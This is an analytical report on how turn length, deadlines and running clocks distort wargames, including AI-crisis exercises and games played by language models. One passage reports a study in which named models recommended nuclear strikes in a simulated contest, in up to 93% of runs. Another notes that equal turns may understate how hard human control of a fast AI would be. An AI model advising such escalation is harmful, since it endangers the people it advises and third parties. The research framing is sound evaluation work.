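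Designers often want to run several models at once to save real time. This can create contradictions if one agent's action changes the shared record while another agent is still reading it. For example, China's model might learn that a chip factory has burned down while the US model, deciding on the same simulated day, still counts on the factory's output. The two countries would then disagree about a basic fact because of the order in which their requests reached the program, and observers might mistake this for a diplomatic misunderstanding.

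### What carries over to policy simulations

These benchmarks test games and office tasks in which seconds matter, so their scores don't predict how models would handle a crisis that lasts for months. A minute of thinking takes up about 0.002% of a month, so a simulation with one-month turns can ignore it. But in a simulated cyberattack that changes every ten seconds, a model that thinks for a minute would miss six chances to respond.

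Thinking time is also a small part of what delays a real government. A model playing the US government can approve a licensing law without waiting for Congress, lawyers or allies, and advancing the simulated clock with each token it uses wouldn't reproduce those delays. At a rate of 1,000 tokens per simulated day, a government that used 2,000 tokens to reach a decision would take two days, while one that used 10,000 would take ten. The difference would come from how much text each model writes, not from the countries they represent.

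A token clock makes more sense for an AI character, because the tokens represent its own thinking. But if language models play all the roles, the president's cabinet thinks at the same speed as the AI system it is trying to control. Equal turns cancel the AI's speed advantage, so the simulation may make human control look easier than it would be.

The changes in rankings are a reason to be cautious about reports that one model is more aggressive than another. A slow model could miss its chance to attack when the clock keeps running, and so seem more restrained than it does when playing in turns. Payne's comparison avoids this problem because his turns gave every model the same number of moves. But the benchmarks measure success, so they can't show whether a running clock would change how models rank on aggression.

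Payne varied the deadlines and scenarios, the War on the Rocks article varied the weapons and objectives, and Jensen and colleagues varied the wording of single questions. None of them tested whether models act differently in the same crisis when told that each turn lasts a day rather than a month. A model might send an ultimatum in a one-day turn but propose a treaty in a one-month turn, even if the program treated both turns identically.

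The effect of a small wording change is hard to predict. In Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues added a sentence telling the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal, and only one of the eight models became much less deceptive. When they instead told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight.

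## How can designers measure and reduce the distortion?

Every way to reduce the distortion from a game's clock takes playing time, staff or preparation, and none removes it completely. Designers can still choose which errors to accept, because a game about a cyberattack and a game about a treaty don't need the same clock. To measure how much a clock changes the results, they would have to play one scenario many times and vary only the clock.

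Designers can judge any remedy by a standard from *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009), which treats a turn as one long step of game time. What players can do in a turn should match what real decision-makers could do in the time it represents.

Professional advice on meeting this standard rests mostly on experience. Perla and Markowitz, for example, interviewed leading US wargamers. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises designers to give players enough time to think and react, and enough turns to live with the consequences of their decisions. It also advises them to avoid fitting in too many turns and to use playtests to settle the number. The handbook cites no experiments to support this advice. Goldhamer and Speier's *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) already listed variants of RAND's early political games that they thought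 any thorough study should test.

### Remedies that keep the turns

The easiest remedy is to give each policy its own delay. A facilitator's card might list 25 months for a licensing law and a week for an emergency order. In a game with three-month turns, the order would take effect almost at once and the law during the ninth turn after the decision. Players in a one-year game would soon see that the law can't take effect in time and look for something faster.

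The organisers have to research these delays beforehand, guess how long they should last, and keep track of them during play. A fixed delay also stays the same whether a government is frightened or relaxed. A facilitator could instead roll dice for a delay of one to three years and let players use an action to shorten it. Neither method reproduces the staff work that would go into a real law.

In *On Free-Form Gaming*, Jones (1985) drew on three decades of running free-form games, many at RAND. He acknowledged that small groups can't accurately represent how long large organisations take to advise their leaders. His partial remedy was to have subteams play the advisory agencies, which takes more players and more time.

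Designers can also let players act between turns. The facilitator can interrupt the discussion when news of a theft would have reached the government, so the reaction lag depends on how fast the government can act, not on when the next turn starts. But three ten-minute interrupts take as long as a half-hour round. Players also learn from an interrupt, as from any inject, that the news matters.

Contingent orders avoid the interruption. Jones's teams could write down moves that would take effect only if a specified event happened. For example, an AI lab could order its staff to disconnect a data centre if they found signs of theft, and the facilitator would apply the order on the day they found them. This works only for events the players foresee.

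Major General Link of the US Air Force told Perla and Markowitz about a large computer-driven game that used neither remedy. At the end of a day's play, Link's team told the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight, the controllers moved the game clock forward several weeks. The enemy changed its route towards a friendly capital, but the controllers had Link's aircraft spend those weeks bombing positions that the enemy had left. It would have helped if the team had ordered its aircraft to follow the enemy if it moved, or if the controllers had followed Jones's rule against skipping a situation in which a team might want to change its plan.

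Organisers can weaken the last-turn effect by ending the game at random. For example, they might roll a die after the sixth turn and every later turn, and stop on a one. The game would then last five more turns on average, or two and a half hours with half-hour rounds. Stopping on a one, two or three would reduce the average to one more turn, but would give players more reason to treat each turn as the last. In either case, players could still guess roughly when the game will end from the length of the booking, and any real reasons to hurry would remain.

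Organisers could also tell players when the game will end but ensure that the consequences of their last moves still matter. Jones noted that a team might choose differently if it knows it has only one move than if it has to live with the results. Organisers could announce at the start that the facilitator will describe the year after the last turn and judge each team by its position at the end of that year. This might take half an hour. It would discourage a last-minute war only if the players trust the facilitator to work out the war's effects.

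### Turns that shorten as events speed up

The US Army War College varies the length of turns in Pacific Strategy, a three-day game in which students fight over Taiwan. According to the college's online journal, War Room (2026), the first day covers a six-month crisis in which both sides prepare for war. The second day has two one-month turns, in which China invades and the United States responds. The third day covers 72 hours of fighting in two turns.

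If each day has eight hours of play, the ratio of simulated time to real time falls from about 550:1 on the first day to 180:1 on the second and 9:1 on the third. Using the earlier formula of one and a half turns, the average lag between an unexpected event and a response falls from about 45 days with one-month turns to 54 hours with 36-hour turns.

The extra detail takes work. In each turn, the teams have an hour to submit a reconnaissance plan. Later they brief the faculty for 30 minutes and hand in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty use a language model to help work out the results and to turn the two sides' plans for the six-month crisis into a dated sequence of events, which fills in some of what a long turn would leave out. Instructors have to check the model's output because it sometimes invents facts.

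The schedule reflects an assumption about which period deserves attention. Three days of fighting get as much playing time as six months of crisis, and the invasion comes on the second day. That suits a course on planning military campaigns. A game about preventing a war would need short turns before the invasion, when leaders could still make offers and call each other's bluffs.

Designers can instead let events determine the length of each turn. In Jutland, a 1967 board game that Perla and Markowitz describe, players move fleets around the North Sea in steps of several hours. When two fleets meet, the players switch to steps of a few minutes and command individual ships. Afterward, they return to the longer steps. An AI exercise could use three-month turns until somebody steals a model, then one-day turns until the crisis ends. Players who aren't involved would have to wait, and some might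 lose track of how much time a turn represents. Perla and Markowitz warn that changes in clock speed can confuse and annoy people who are new to wargames.

If AI progress is speeding up, designers can have each turn cover a quarter of the current doubling time, so that every doubling takes four turns. This gives players time to respond to fast progress, but the game can still take longer than an afternoon. If capability grows 64-fold, it doubles six times, so the game needs 24 turns, or 12 hours at half an hour of play per turn, whether the growth takes two years or two months.

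Perla and Markowitz described a similar limit with a military example. If players need an hour to play each day of a 90-day war, the game takes 90 hours. They saw no technical solution as long as people play the roles.

Organisers can save some time during a game by preparing results in advance. Before a game about a humanitarian emergency, designers at CNA, the US research organisation where Perla and Markowitz worked, listed the players' main possible first moves and worked out where each would lead. After the players chose, the designers adjusted the closest prepared result and moved the clock forward several months. This approach takes much more work before the game, and it can push players towards the options the designers expected, because anything else gets an improvised answer.

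### Global 21 and the running clock

In 2026 the US Naval War College held Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, which had over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe how detailed computer models made it hard to keep the college's usual turns.

In those turns, players write orders for their forces and then stop. Experts work out what happens, usually overnight, and the next turn begins. For Global 21, the college added a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard that helped determine which ships each side could find and track. Models like these need details that senior commanders don't normally decide, such as a ship's course or the number of missiles in a salvo. They also need decisions while they are running, after the admiral has finished the turn. If an enemy ship appears halfway through the simulation, the admiral's orders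 might not cover it.

The organisers solved this by splitting the decisions between two time scales. Most players still played in turns, but a few on each side served on a "Battle Watch". During adjudication, these players followed the battle minute by minute and made the tactical decisions, within the limits of the orders their commanders had submitted.

An AI exercise could borrow this arrangement. A lab's leaders might make decisions once per one-month turn, while one player acts as the lab's security chief and can respond to an attack at any time. The leaders could authorise the security chief to disconnect servers but not to retaliate. The lab could then contain a theft within hours, as a real one might. The arrangement shortens the lag only for delegated decisions, so the leaders would still wait until the next turn to decide whether to tell the government.

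It also makes the results harder to interpret. Analysts in Global 21 had to separate the Battle Watch's decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs. In the AI version, a security chief might disconnect a rival's servers by mistake, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the lab's leaders had chosen to escalate.

Compton and colleagues report that the new tools required more computers, specialists, staff and space. Running models throughout a game could mean replacing a small adjudication team with model operators, data managers and analysts who work in parallel. They think this is worthwhile only if the game's purpose requires it.

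They also warn designers not to let the technology determine the game's timing. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build the turns around that hour, or to accept only decisions that they can enter into the model. The same could happen in an AI exercise that uses a language model as the facilitator. Designers can schedule a break if its answer takes ten minutes, but they shouldn't use that wait to decide how much game time should pass.

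Designers could go further and keep the clock running for everyone. This removes the wait for the next turn but creates a different problem because leaders and the people who carry out their decisions work at different speeds. Perla and Markowitz give the example of a regional commander who plans a battle with two aircraft carriers while national leaders are still debating whether to move one elsewhere. If the decision to move it arrives late, either the commander loses a carrier without warning or everyone has to stop and rewrite the orders. In an AI exercise, a lab might plan a training run for a data centre that the cabinet is about to close.

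Naval War College games in 2000 and 2001 reduced this problem by having the people who decided the results of the fighting work at least two days of game time ahead of the commanders above them. They tracked coming events on a long whiteboard or paper display. This keeps results ready when the commanders need them, but the people working ahead have to anticipate the commanders' orders.

A running clock is therefore best for incidents that last hours or days. For longer periods, turns at least leave people time to talk, and Perla and Markowitz recommended turns to the same college in 2009.

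### Games that last for weeks

Organisers can also reduce the compression by asking players for more time. Jones considered three or four turns usual, each with three to four hours for the players and another three to four for the people running the game. That adds up to 18 to 32 hours, compared with about four for many AI exercises.

The first case in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) is a much longer game, which Major General Grierson ran over five months in 1905. It simulated a war between Germany and France, with detailed planning in real time. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, and by then the Germans had won. Britain reworked its plans as a result.

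The slow pace may not fully explain this, because somebody could have checked the number of ships in an afternoon. But a group that had to move an army in one half-hour turn might easily have accepted the seven-day estimate. Long games give players time to check whether their plans can work.

Few officials could give up five months, but they don't all have to play at the same time. Perla and Markowitz describe games in which junior players work through the details while a senior commander checks in after a day at their real job and makes decisions that take effect the next day. Participants might also talk to each other between sessions. Jones thought leaks could seriously compromise a game, so he told players not to discuss it outside their rooms until it was over, but that rule would be hard to enforce for weeks. The scenario could also be out of date before the players finish it, because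 if AI capability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold during a five-month game.

More time may also help less than organisers hope. One person who had played an AI Futures game of more than six hours and a different AI game of 90 minutes thought they had perhaps learned about as much from the shorter one. This is one person's impression of two different games, and people can learn a lot from a game that misrepresents how governments behave. Still, organisers should find out whether extra hours change players' decisions before asking senior officials for a whole day.

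### A test that changes only the clock

Suppose designers want to know whether three-month turns lead to more attacks than one-month turns. They write one scenario about a year of competition between two governments and two AI labs, and give every group the same objectives and briefs. Half the groups, chosen at random, play four three-month turns of 30 minutes each. The others play 12 one-month turns of ten minutes each, so all groups have two hours to play the year.

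Designers who compare three-month turns with one-month turns also have to keep the other rules equivalent. If teams could take two actions per turn in both versions, those with one-month turns would get three times as many actions over the same simulated period. Designers should instead allow six actions in a three-month turn and two in a one-month turn, and set policy delays in months, not turns. Before the first game, they define what counts as escalation, such as an armed attack or a cyberattack that destroys equipment. Someone who doesn't know which version a group played then uses that definition to judge a record of the game with the turn breaks removed.

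To test the last-turn effect, organisers could give every group the same scenario and vary only whether the group knows which turn is the last. They would tell half the groups that the game ends after the sixth turn, and the other half that a coin toss after the sixth turn will decide whether play continues. They could then compare what the groups do on the sixth turn without lying to anyone. This design avoids the main weakness of Payne's comparison, in which the games with deadlines also had different stories.

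The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of games that escalate in the two versions, and p̄ is their average, a standard formula for the number of games per version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If escalation rises from 50% to 80% of games, the formula gives about 39 games per version, or 78 in all. Detecting an increase from 50% to 95% would take about 15 games per version, while detecting an increase from 50% to 65% would take about 170.

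RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots cover four and six runs, respectively. Those exercises had other purposes, but samples that small would be almost useless for this test. With six games per version, even an increase from 50% to 80% in how often an outcome occurs would be statistically significant less than 4% of the time under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Having 12 players per game doesn't solve the problem, because they influence each other and produce one shared outcome.

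The full test would take 78 two-hour games with 12 players each, or 1,872 player hours. RAND's Day After series has already used more than 1,400 player hours across nine scenarios, so an organisation of RAND's size could run the test if it were willing to play the same scenario in every game.

A randomised test doesn't need two games to be alike, though some wargamers doubt that games can be compared in this way. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers wargames impossible to reproduce because they depend on human decisions. Jones pointed out that people who play a series of games learn from one to the next, while new players bring different ideas each time. If each group plays once and chance decides which version it gets, the differences between groups tend to even out as the number of games grows. The results would apply only to similar players, so 78 games with students wouldn't show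 how cabinet members react to a longer turn.

A facilitator with only one group can use a less rigorous method, such as returning to the moment before an attack and asking what the team would have done with another month. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* explains that a seminar wargame can move its timeline backwards and forwards to explore alternatives. The team already knows how the attack turned out, so its answer can suggest an effect worth testing but can't measure it.

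### What language models can add

According to War on the Rocks, researchers can run hundreds of games between language models in hours, while dozens of human games take months. Designers could therefore use models to test all eight combinations of two turn lengths, two kinds of ending and two orders of moves, which would take 312 runs at 39 games each. They could then use their limited supply of human players to test whichever change made the most difference.

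The runs can't replace the human games, though, because repetition doesn't remove a model's biases. The War on the Rocks article compares this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise figure, but it is still wrong. If a model tends to escalate when it reads the word "deadline", a thousand runs will measure that tendency precisely without showing whether officials share it. Using several models helps researchers find differences between them, but the models may share biases if they learned from similar texts.

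Models also can't replace human players who are rushed, tired or curious to see a war before the game ends. Designers who want to rely on model runs should first play some matching games with people and check whether the same change to the clock affects people and models similarly.

Even with many runs, a whole game is a complicated way to study one decision, because an early threat can lead two groups to very different situations by the last turn. Designers can avoid this by using a fixed history, in which every player reads the same account of the earlier turns and chooses only the next move.

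In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used this method to test whether the language of a prompt affects a model's choices. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a contest over a resource. The prompt described nine rounds of rising tension, and the model chose a move for the tenth and final round. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. When its country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The model had made no earlier moves that could have caused this difference.

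The same design could test the last-turn effect. Researchers would keep the first nine rounds the same and change only whether they tell the model that the tenth is final or that play will continue. Claude mentioned the final round in one of its explanations for launching, but Touchent told every model that the round was final, so the experiment can't show whether that affected the decision.

Touchent's results also suggest two precautions for testing whether a last turn makes a model more aggressive. Researchers would need a situation in which the model sometimes holds back, because GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every situation and language, which left almost no room for an increase. They would also need to keep the rest of the wording identical, because telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate with the English prompt from 40% to 93%.

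Human groups can also use fixed histories. If 78 groups of 12 spend half an hour reading the history and choosing one move, the test takes 468 player hours, a quarter of the time for the full games. The method leaves out anything that builds up over several turns, such as trust or an arms race. It can show whether players are more willing to attack on a known last turn, but not whether long turns make them more likely to reach a crisis.

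### What organisers should disclose

Most organisers won't run 78 games, but any of them can publish enough about their clock for readers to look for its effects. A report on an exercise should state:

- how much game time and playing time each turn took, including any jumps or changes of speed;
- when players learned of each important event, when their responses took effect, and how the organisers chose the delays;
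- whether players moved simultaneously, how many actions they had, and whether anyone could act between turns;
- what players knew about the ending, and why play stopped when it did;
- which events, and how much of the pace of AI progress, the organisers fixed in advance;
- how many times they ran the exercise, what they changed between runs, and how many runs ended each way;
- for language-model players, whether the clock ran while they were thinking, and what happened if an answer came late.
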